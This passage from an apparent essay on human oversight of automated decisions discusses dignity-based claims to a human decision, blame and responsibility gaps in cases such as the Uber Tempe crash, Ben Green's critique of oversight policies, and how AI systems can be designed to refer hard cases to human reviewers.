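The method still produces a score for each reviewer. The company should tell reviewers that it runs such tests and who sees the results. Team averages may be enough for outsiders, but someone inside the company has to see individual figures, because an average of three minutes per case can hide one reviewer who takes five seconds. If an affected person contests a decision, the company may also need to show how long the reviewer spent on that case.

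Reviewers also need some freedom to talk about their work. The public learned what Meta's glasses had recorded because workers in Nairobi spoke to journalists. Meta later ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. A confidentiality rule can forbid reviewers to identify anyone they see and still let them report what kind of material they review.

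## Dignity and the claim to a human decision

A bank could keep strangers from seeing the translator's bank statements by letting software decide alone, but many people would still want a person to decide. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that endorse letting a person review important automated decisions and have the final say. European data protection law already limits decisions made by software alone. Supporters often base the right to a human decision on dignity, which could justify it even where a person decides no better than the software.

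Dignity is the status that makes it wrong to treat a person merely as an object. The idea owes much to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to an end. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a 2006 case in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane, because doing so would have meant people being "treated as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights".

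This case also shows how dignity differs from welfare, fairness and courtesy. The court's objection did not depend on the passengers' welfare, meaning how well their lives went, since they might have lost only a few minutes of life. It would also have stood if the rule had been fair to passengers by treating all hijacked planes alike, or if they had received a courteous radio message before the missile was fired.

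### Can only a person recognise a person?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall to define dignity as an especially weighty form of recognition respect. Recognition respect means giving a fact, such as that someone is a dentist or that she is a person, the right weight in a decision.

One argument for human decisions is that anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes her recognition, which requires understanding that she has a life of her own to lead. On this view, software cannot understand that, so a human has to decide.

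Huq objects to the assumption that human officials show people more respect than machines do. An official in a busy welfare office may judge a claimant in minutes, take a dislike to her, or make her describe her failings to a powerful stranger. Some people may feel that their dignity is safer with a machine, which does not judge them in this way.

The objection shows that human decisions can be disrespectful, but the argument requires only that people are capable of recognition. If an official treats a claimant with contempt, she can complain that he should have known better, a complaint that would make no sense about a machine. Still, the official's capacity for recognition is of little use to her if he never exercises it. The argument therefore supports a claim to an official who has the time and the will to consider her, rather than to just any official.

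It also assumes that recognition has to come at the moment of decision. But the people who design a pension formula can think hard about pensioners' lives, and a pensioner has no obvious reason to feel insulted when a computer applies it. The argument is stronger where the decision passes judgement on someone. Through a criminal sentence, a community condemns what one of its members did, and software does not belong to that community.

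### Judgement beyond categories

The computer scientist Reuben Binns has written about individual justice, which requires judging each person on her own circumstances, including ones that nobody thought to list. The idea goes back to Aristotle's remark that general terms cannot cover everything about human behaviour. A statistical model bases its results on what happened to similar people, and it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, however many features it uses. Individual justice therefore requires someone who can look beyond the record.

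An algorithm wrongly cut Tammy Dobbs's medical assistance in half because it ignored one of her health conditions, and it took a lawsuit to uncover the mistake (Cox, 2026, *Hardwiring Hercules?*). An official who met her might have asked about the condition at the start.

Huq replies that officials also sort people into categories, and that the law often requires it. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, other facts about the claimant are irrelevant whether a person or a machine decides. Discretion can also make decisions less consistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

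Huq accepts a narrower version of the argument, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses from those odds that the screen is blue now, while a friend walking past believes it is blue because it looks blue. If both are wrong, the owner was unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight or attention.

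Huq sees no general objection to using the owner's kind of evidence for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. But evidence about the particular occasion can matter more in deciding whether someone did something wrong, which was the question when Michigan's software accused people of fraud. This supports a claim to individual evidence, though software could in principle examine that evidence too.

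The premise about recorded features has also become less secure, because it describes models that take in a fixed list of facts. A language model can read a claimant's letter and respond to a circumstance nobody listed, though it may still respond differently from a judge. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Some people would call the judges' response individual justice, and others would call it bias. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

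Cox has a reply that does not depend on what software can read. A judge may know all the facts and still be unsure what the law requires. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in a strict view, which favours the defendant but treats a ruling for the claimant as a minor mistake. She gives a 10 per cent chance to a generous view, which favours the claimant and treats a ruling for the defendant as a huge mistake. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a huge one as 100, the expected loss is 0.9 (0.9 × 1) for a ruling for the claimant and 10 (0.1 × 100) for a ruling for the defendant. She may reasonably rule for the claimant, while software built to apply the more likely view would rule for the defendant.

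The numbers are only illustrative, because the two views may share no scale for measuring mistakes, as Cox acknowledges. A programmer could tell software to weigh the stakes but would have to choose the scale before seeing the cases, whereas a judge can reconsider when a claimant raises something new. This is a good reason to keep people involved where the standard is in doubt, but not where everyone agrees on the rule and the only task is to apply it.

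### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who co-wrote *Strange Loops*, and Stephen Henderson made a different argument in 2019, which they call role-reversibility. Citizens of a democracy are equals, they argue, and equals should judge one another only if those who judge could also be judged. Software cannot stand trial, lose its home or go to prison, so on this view it should not judge people who can. The legal system would be ready for robot judges once robots could also be defendants. Their main example is the jury, whose members can look at the defendant and think that it might have been them.

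Evidence that people judge inconsistently does not weaken this argument, because it does not depend on humans producing better results. Its weak point is the premise that human judges really could change places with the people they judge. A judge with a secure salary will probably never apply for housing benefit. She is subject to the same laws as a claimant, but this may do little to make her imagine being one.

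Citizens might also vote to let software decide everyone's cases, including their own. They would then be equals under a system they had chosen, but nobody would think "that could be me" while deciding a particular case. How much that loss matters depends on whether role-reversibility is valuable for what goes on in a juror's mind or for the equality between citizens. Either way, the argument fits criminal trials best and barely applies to bank loans, because a bank does not judge its customers as a fellow citizen.

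### A hearing and reasons

Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when someone looked into it. Many people would say that she had a right to that person's attention. Someone who could lose a home should be able to give her side and learn the reasons for the decision. She needs a listener who understands what she says and can change the decision because of it, and if only a person can do this, the listener must be a person. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure.

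Huq points out that the state often acts without hearings or reasons. Legislators can cut a benefit without hearing each person who receives it, and the US Supreme Court usually gives no reasons when it declines to take a case. But an official who singles out one claimant seems to owe her more than a legislature owes everyone affected by a general law, and US law makes roughly this distinction.

The reasons a human judge gives can also mislead, even when the judge is honest. The judge in Cox's example might write an opinion that defends the generous view and leave out that she thought it probably wrong. Cox concludes that demanding the decision-maker's real reasons does not favour people over machines. A written opinion is still useful if the claimant can attack its reasoning on appeal, whatever the judge was thinking. Software that wrote a reasoned ruling could give the claimant the same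 opportunity.

Huq also warns that human review may create more mistakes than it removes. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 people appeal. The official who hears the appeals corrects 80 per cent of the wrong refusals but reverses 10 per cent of the right ones.

| Who appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
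| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 people with good cases and 160 without | 32 | 16 | 34 |
| 10 people with good cases and 190 without | 8 | 19 | 61 |

With this official, appeals reduce errors only if people with good cases are much more likely to appeal than others. Huq doubts that they are, because wealth, knowledge and social class also affect who appeals. Organisations can improve the chance that appeals reduce errors by making it easy to appeal.

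Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", supported by testing and audits of the whole system. This could prevent more mistakes than individual appeals do. But an audit that improves the software next year does not help Taylor find a home now, and an organisation with enough money can offer both audits and appeals. Huq adds that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of mercy cannot justify a right to a human decision. A claimant could still be entitled to have someone consider her plea, even if that person is free to refuse it.

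### What if machines are more accurate?

If officials wrongly refused 80 of every 1,000 eligible claimants and software wrongly refused only 50, insisting on officials would deny 30 more people their benefit, and those people have dignity too. Langford (2020) asks critics of automation to weigh machine failures against human ones. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) answer such comparisons by arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so human error alone does not justify handing those decisions to machines.

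More accurate machines would weaken the case for human hearings as a way to find mistakes, and the case for individual justice insofar as it means noticing more facts. But Cox's point about unsettled standards would still hold, because nobody can measure accuracy without first deciding what counts as a right answer. The arguments from recognition and role-reversibility would also hold, because neither depends on people making fewer mistakes than machines.

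Those two arguments may justify giving up some accuracy in a criminal trial, where a community condemns one of its members. Even there the loss of accuracy must be small, because a wrongful conviction is itself a serious failure of respect. For housing benefit, leaving 30 more families without help seems far too great a harm to accept for the sake of a human decision. A fairer arrangement might let software approve claims by itself and let anyone it would refuse see an official who has time to listen.

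### Three cases

Nevada planned to use software to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefit claims. The state aimed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would review each draft, then sign or revise it.

None of the four arguments supports having a referee who signs without reading, because he has neither considered the claimant nor heard her. He could lose his own job and need the same benefit, but that possibility cannot influence a decision he never thought about. Five minutes may also be too short for a conscientious referee. The transcript of an hour-long hearing runs to roughly 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read. A referee who had conducted the hearing might need only five minutes because he would remember it.

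Suppose a patient can see a doctor for six minutes or spend as long as she likes with a machine that diagnoses more accurately. The machine asks what worries her and explains the options until she understands them. The doctor interrupts her and chooses a treatment without asking what she wants. The machine is better for her welfare, and probably for her dignity too, because she needs those explanations to make her own decision about her body. The machine may have no real concern for her, but the doctor is not showing any either. She would do better with a doctor who had twenty minutes, perhaps because the machine had already asked the routine questions. If the clinic cannot offer that, it should let her choose between the doctor and the machine.

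Finally, an official might hear an appeal but have no power to change the result. A conversation with someone who can only explain a decision may still be respectful, as when a nurse goes through a test result with a patient, but calling it an appeal is a deception. The claimant prepares her case and tells a stranger about her illness, although nothing she says can make a difference. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that confusion about whether a human really has a say in a decision can injure people's dignity. A kind official could even make things worse if the claimant goes home feeling listened to and misses the deadline for going to court.

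### Feeling respected and being respected

Experiments generally find that people prefer human decisions, but the preference depends on the procedure and the result. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. So part of what people miss in an AI judge seems to be a hearing and reasons they can follow, and a machine might be able to provide both.

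Also in 2022, Sarah Bankins, Paul Formosa and colleagues asked people to imagine decisions by a person or an AI in six areas of personnel management. Participants generally felt more respected when a person decided and when the decision went their way. On some measures, they preferred a favourable decision by an AI to an unfavourable one by a person.

People also seem to accept some mixed arrangements. In a 2020 experiment on decision-making in the European Union, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich found that people thought it most democratic for politicians to decide without AI. But they rated the process and results just as highly when politicians and an AI system decided together, and they tended to reject decisions by AI alone. The experiment was about policy, so people might respond differently to a decision about their own benefits.

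These results describe how respected people feel, which can differ from how much respect they receive. Winning makes a decision feel more respectful, but an official can treat a claimant with full respect and still refuse her. The powerless appeal official may also leave people feeling respected while deceiving them. Participants judged imagined or described decisions and had no home or job at stake.

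How people feel about their treatment still matters. Courts require judges to step aside even when they only appear biased, because people need to be able to trust the court. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people comply more readily with officials they think have treated them fairly, although Huq notes that others have recently challenged this evidence. But an organisation that measured only satisfaction could improve its score by hiring friendlier staff without giving them any power.

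Attitudes may also change. Huq suggests that treatment we find dehumanising may seem ordinary to our children, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that people may come to demand decisions by AI. If dignity depends on social convention, what counts as respect could change with these attitudes, but if people have dignity whatever others believe, a society could get used to treating them badly.

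### The overseer's dignity

The people who make human decisions can also suffer indignities. Content moderators often check posts that software has flagged, which means watching violence and abuse so that others don't have to. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. It also agreed to provide counselling and tools that let moderators mute videos or watch them in black and white. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a doctor in Kenya had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, the contractor whose workers later viewed footage from Meta's glasses. They were part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, so the figure does not show how common the disorder is among moderators.

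Every employer uses workers as a means, which Kant's principle allows as long as they are not used merely as a means. A company comes close to using them that way if it hires moderators without telling them what they will see, gives them no way to stop, and drops them when they become ill. Telling applicants beforehand helps, but someone who badly needs the job may accept conditions that nobody should offer, so the company must still limit exposure and pay for treatment.

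Even reviewers who never see anything disturbing can lose control of their work when software sets the pace. If it sends a reviewer 300 cases in an eight-hour day, each case gets 96 seconds, with no breaks. The reviewer cannot give claimants the attention that human review was meant to provide, and may later be blamed for what they signed. Respecting reviewers includes letting them pause the queue, take longer over a hard case, and refuse to sign a decision they have not had time to read.

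A right to a human decision adds to this work. If 10,000 people a year ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the organisation needs 5,000 hours of careful reading, or about three full-time reviewers. If it grants the right without hiring them, its existing staff will have to read faster.

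## Responsibility for an overseen decision

A reviewer who signs 300 decisions a day may later have to answer for the wrong ones. Whether that is fair depends on what "responsible" means, because people use the word in several senses.

Suppose a hospital's dosing software recommends 50 milligrams of a drug for a patient who should get 5 because their kidneys are failing. A nurse gives the 50 milligrams and the patient nearly dies.

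### Cause, liability, blame and account

The nurse is a cause of the harm, because the patient would have been fine without the dose she gave. So are the engineers who built the software and the manager who bought it. A person can be a cause of harm without having done anything wrong.

Liability determines who must legally pay or face punishment. The hospital may have to compensate the patient simply because it employs the nurse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some civil liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

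Blame depends on what the nurse knew and could have done. If she had given this drug hundreds of times and never more than 5 milligrams, she should have stopped when the dose was 50. If the drug was new to her, the screen did not show the usual range, and her managers had told staff to trust the software, she hardly deserves blame.

She may still have to explain to the family or an inquiry what she saw and why she acted as she did. Innocent people can owe such an explanation, and it often helps others find out who was at fault. The hospital also owes an explanation of how it chose the software and what it told the nurses.

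The hospital may therefore have to pay compensation and the nurse may have to explain the decision, while an engineer who hid a failed test deserves the blame. A hospital that makes nurses "responsible for the final dose" has decided little more than who will be asked first for an explanation.

### When everyone has an excuse

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Suppose a patient suffers serious harm because the hospital's software had learned a misleading pattern. Everyone involved has a good excuse, because the engineers tested the software carefully, the hospital took expert advice, the nurse followed her training, and none of them knew about the pattern.

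The law can deal with part of this problem by making the hospital pay whether or not anyone was at fault. It cannot make someone deserve blame in the same way, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible for what they did not control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Medicine has always had accidents for which nobody was to blame, and one more is not alarming in itself, but they will become more common if software chooses the dose and nobody takes over the doctor's responsibility for a bad choice.

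Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose keeping systems under meaningful human control, a phrase from debates about weapons that select their own targets. They build on the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, and derive two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

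### Tracking and tracing on the ward

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. It concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background. The software gave correct answers until it was shown a husky in the snow, which it misidentified.

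Dosing software could similarly learn that intensive care patients get large doses, and base its recommendations on the ward instead of kidney function. It might be right about most patients, but it would fail the tracking condition because it would recommend 50 milligrams no matter how badly the kidneys were working.

The condition applies to people and software together. If the nurse has the kidney results and would refuse the dose, she and the software together track what matters, even though the software alone does not. If she has twenty seconds and no results, her presence changes nothing. The hospital could also change the setting by using the software only for patients with healthy kidneys, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists.

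Tracking does not guarantee good decisions. Managers who cared only about emptying beds could tune the software to do that, and it would respond to their reasons. The system would be under human control, and the managers would be to blame for the results.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. An engineer may know that the software is unreliable for patients with failing kidneys but assume that checking is the nurses' job. The nurse may know that she must answer for the dose but believe that the software is reliable. Neither understands both things, so the ward fails the condition unless someone else does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe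 the same split between programmers and military commanders.

The person who meets the tracing condition could be an engineer at the provider or someone at the hospital. Suppose the hospital's chief pharmacist has studied the test results, knows about the kidney problem, accepts that she will answer for dosing errors, and lets the software run anyway. The overdose then traces back to her decision even if she was at home when it happened, much as a drunk driver's crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

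Both conditions are open to dispute. Doctors who disagree about how much risk to accept in order to relieve pain may also disagree about whether the software responds to the right reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept remains fairly vague and contested in law. A hospital could also formally appoint a pharmacist who never sees the test results, so being "in a position to understand" should require more than a formal appointment and access to the manual.

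### The nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for what a technical system did, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. Crootof and colleagues add that it shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

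In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began.

When Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, many reports likewise concentrated on the pilots. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a pilot had pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

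The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, so the complaint is that they took too much of the blame. Elish contrasts them with the technicians who used the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians had no sign of a fault except patients' reports of pain. By the time the overdoses became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already identified the manufacturer's error, and the press blamed the computer. Operators seem most exposed to blame just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

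Elish chose a few famous cases and studied how people described them, so the paper cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs to others. Crootof and colleagues, however, report that US judges regularly assign liability for robot accidents to the human in the loop rather than to people further removed who helped cause them.

### Two collisions

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

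The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and to leave such emergencies to the driver. Uber had also disabled the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

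Vasquez could probably have prevented the death, since the NTSB found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The case is therefore not a moral crumple zone if the term requires a failure that the person could not have prevented. It fits Elish's own definition better, because Vasquez's control was limited and Uber had made a lapse more likely. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars and rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB's chair called the crash "the last link in a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

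The legal consequences were much more one-sided than these findings. Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. A prosecutor later decided that the company was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). Investigators said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on one phone while she looked at work messages on another, and that sending her out alone had made a crash inevitable.

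Uber was held responsible in some ways. It settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, and the NTSB's investigation made its decisions public. But the company paid money, while its employee, Vasquez, received a criminal conviction. Vasquez deserved some blame for looking away, and so did the people who left her alone with a system they expected to fail sometimes.

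Blame went higher up, to the Navy itself, after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship had computerised steering but no AI. The captain ordered the crew to keep steering on one touch-screen console and move speed control to another, but a sailor accidentally moved the steering too. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. Federal investigators gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures.

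The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did the chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the consoles. The Navy also removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, which had had several accidents that year. It later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which suggests that the design was part of the problem. But courts-martial try members of the armed forces, so they could not try the company that built the consoles.

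### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that people blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published studies in which participants read about fatal crashes of cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made errors, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars.

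Fear of blame could also affect whether overseers override an AI system. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient after advice from an AI system. Participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard care instead brought the doctor no similar protection. A clinician who wants to avoid being sued may therefore have good reason to accept a recommendation of standard care even when the patient needs something else.

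Both experiments used short written scenarios, so they are better evidence of first impressions than of what a jury would decide after weeks of testimony. They also do not show how much blame people would shift to an employer if they learned that it had chosen the system and set the workload.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

If the nearest person tends to take the blame, a rule requiring human oversight may protect the organisation more than the public. Ben Green makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when a particular decision is made, so his argument does not apply to systemic oversight.

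He first argues that people cannot do what these policies require. He cites research on automation bias and harmful overrides, as well as police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Bainbridge's irony also applies, because agencies ask staff to check an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

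Green concludes from this that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, which relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in risk scores, upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, but allowing it to do so brings back the risks that worried the court.

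The policies also shift responsibility to people lower in the hierarchy. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the vendors had put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

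Green would therefore make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police, because even perfect oversight would not make them just. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. An agency that wanted to combine human judgment with an algorithm would have to test whether the combination improves decisions, first with lay people and then with its own staff. It would then publish the results and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology after a public meeting.

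In the hospital, this would mean planting wrong doses in a simulation and counting how many the nurses catch, before the software is used with any patient.

### What can be said for imperfect review

Even a reviewer who misses many errors gives affected people someone to appeal to. Green replies that appeals come after the harm, that many people lack the knowledge or means to use them, and that reviewers often change decisions for the worse. This is a good answer if review is only for correcting errors, but Crootof and colleagues also list giving reasons and being answerable among the purposes of a human in the loop. After an overdose, the patient's family will want someone to explain what happened, and a successful trial of the software two years earlier is no substitute for that. Green also says that simply removing review would be a mistake.

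His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too sweeping. Call screeners in Allegheny County reduced the racial disparities that their software alone would have produced, and recruiters at Jobindex contacted a more balanced group than its AI recommended. But his conclusion also follows from the weaker claim that nobody can safely assume in advance that reviewers will succeed. The mixed evidence supports that claim and is enough to justify requiring a test.

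The claim that review requirements legitimise bad systems is harder to establish, because it depends on what governments would have done without the requirements. Green gives telling examples but does not compare places with and without such rules. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from five case studies, in which laws that simply added or removed a human either harmed the value they were meant to protect or did not advance it. Like Green's examples, these cases show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

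Institutional approval could become a formality too. A city council that approves a bad algorithm based on a thin report may give the algorithm more legitimacy than a tired reviewer could. Tests in a quiet room may also poorly predict what nurses will notice at four in the morning, which is why Green wants agencies to keep monitoring after approval.

Green is right only if review requirements make agencies less careful about what they adopt and the bodies that approve systems can recognise a bad one. The case for imperfect review depends on reviewers being able to change the result, affected people being able to reach them, and agencies not using the reviewers as an excuse to skip testing. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds that someone, like the chief pharmacist who meets the tracing condition, must have the power to suspend a system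 and accept responsibility when it fails.

A hospital could satisfy both sides by testing whether nurses catch wrong doses and giving patients someone to complain to. The two sides disagree only if the nurses fail the test. Green would then keep the software off the ward, while a defender of imperfect review might still use it and rely on complaints to correct errors. Green has the better case for drug doses, because no appeal can undo an overdose. An appeal is worth more to someone whose benefit has stopped, because an official can restore the payments with arrears, provided the claimant can afford to wait.

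## Designing the systems and jobs that support overseers

If nurses miss most of the wrong doses in a hospital's test, the hospital can drop the dosing software. Or it can keep the software and change which doses the nurses check, what they see on the screen and how much time they have, and then test them again.

### Which cases should go to a person

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases. It gets 2 per cent of the 800 easy ones wrong and 25 per cent of the 200 hard ones. People get 10 per cent wrong.

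| Who decides | Errors in 800 easy cases | Errors in 200 hard cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| People decide everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The AI refers the hard cases to people | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| The same, but people get 25 per cent of hard cases wrong | 16 | 50 | 66 |

Referring the hard cases works best because each case goes to whoever is less likely to get it wrong. In general, a system should refer a case when the AI's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of the review (*c*):

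*L*(AI) > *L*(person) + *c*

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. If every error counts as 1 and a review counts as 0.05 of an error, the hard cases qualify for review (0.25 > 0.10 + 0.05) and the easy ones do not (0.02 < 0.10 + 0.05).

In the last row of the table, the gain has disappeared, but the organisation has still paid for 200 reviews. It could not have predicted this from people's overall error rate, which is still 10 per cent if they get 6.25 per cent of easy cases and 25 per cent of hard ones wrong. The organisation has to measure how well people do on the cases it plans to refer to them.

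People are most likely to do better on hard cases when they can get information the AI lacks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that such information lets a person beat even the best possible model of the recorded data. A loan officer has this advantage if they can phone the applicant, but may not if they see only the file the software has already processed.

The system also has to identify which cases are hard. If it picked 200 of the 1,000 at random, about 160 would be easy, and there would be about 73 errors in total, more than if the AI had decided everything. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases by themselves, since many cannot detect when a case exceeds their abilities. It suggests designing welfare software to alert an official when, for example, a claimant's records conflict with their declared income.

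Two systems can be almost equally accurate and still need very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a way to measure how much review an AI agent needs to reach a given level of reliability. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of cases to reach the same target. Over 10,000 cases, choosing the second system would save 960 reviews.

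Reviewers' time also limits how many cases a system can usefully refer. If they can handle only 100 of the 200 hard cases, total errors rise from 36 to 51. If the system refers all 200 anyway, a queue builds up, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the drawback of a referral as varying with the length of the queue. A case worth referring when the queue is short may not be worth the wait when it is long.

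### How a system learns when to refer

To train a system to refer cases to people, developers can use past cases for which they know the right answer and what people decided. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods. The first and simplest refers the cases in which the model is least confident. The second also predicts how likely people are to be wrong and compares that with the model's confidence. The third trains the model and the referral rule together. In each, the developer sets a threshold so that the system refers a chosen share of cases, such as 10 per cent.

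All three methods referred a disproportionate share of the rarer cases. On chest X-rays, where about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung, they referred 38 to 48 per cent of collapsed-lung cases when the overall target was 10 per cent. A hospital may want exactly this, but it means that rare cases make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees than of all cases.

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of cases affects accuracy by asking 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When half the images were smooth, people classified 72 per cent of the smooth ones correctly. When 90 per cent were smooth, this fell to 62 per cent. One tentative explanation is that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. The participants were not astronomers, and experts may be less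 affected. But the result means that an error rate measured on ordinary cases may not hold for cases referred to reviewers. Telling reviewers to expect an uneven mix is a simple precaution.

The Swedish breast-screening trial is the best large test of using AI to direct human attention. The software rated each examination's risk and sent high-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. About 90 per cent went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists found more cancers while doing much less reading. But the software also marked suspicious areas for them, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the routing. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the results do not support leaving the low-risk ones to the AI alone.

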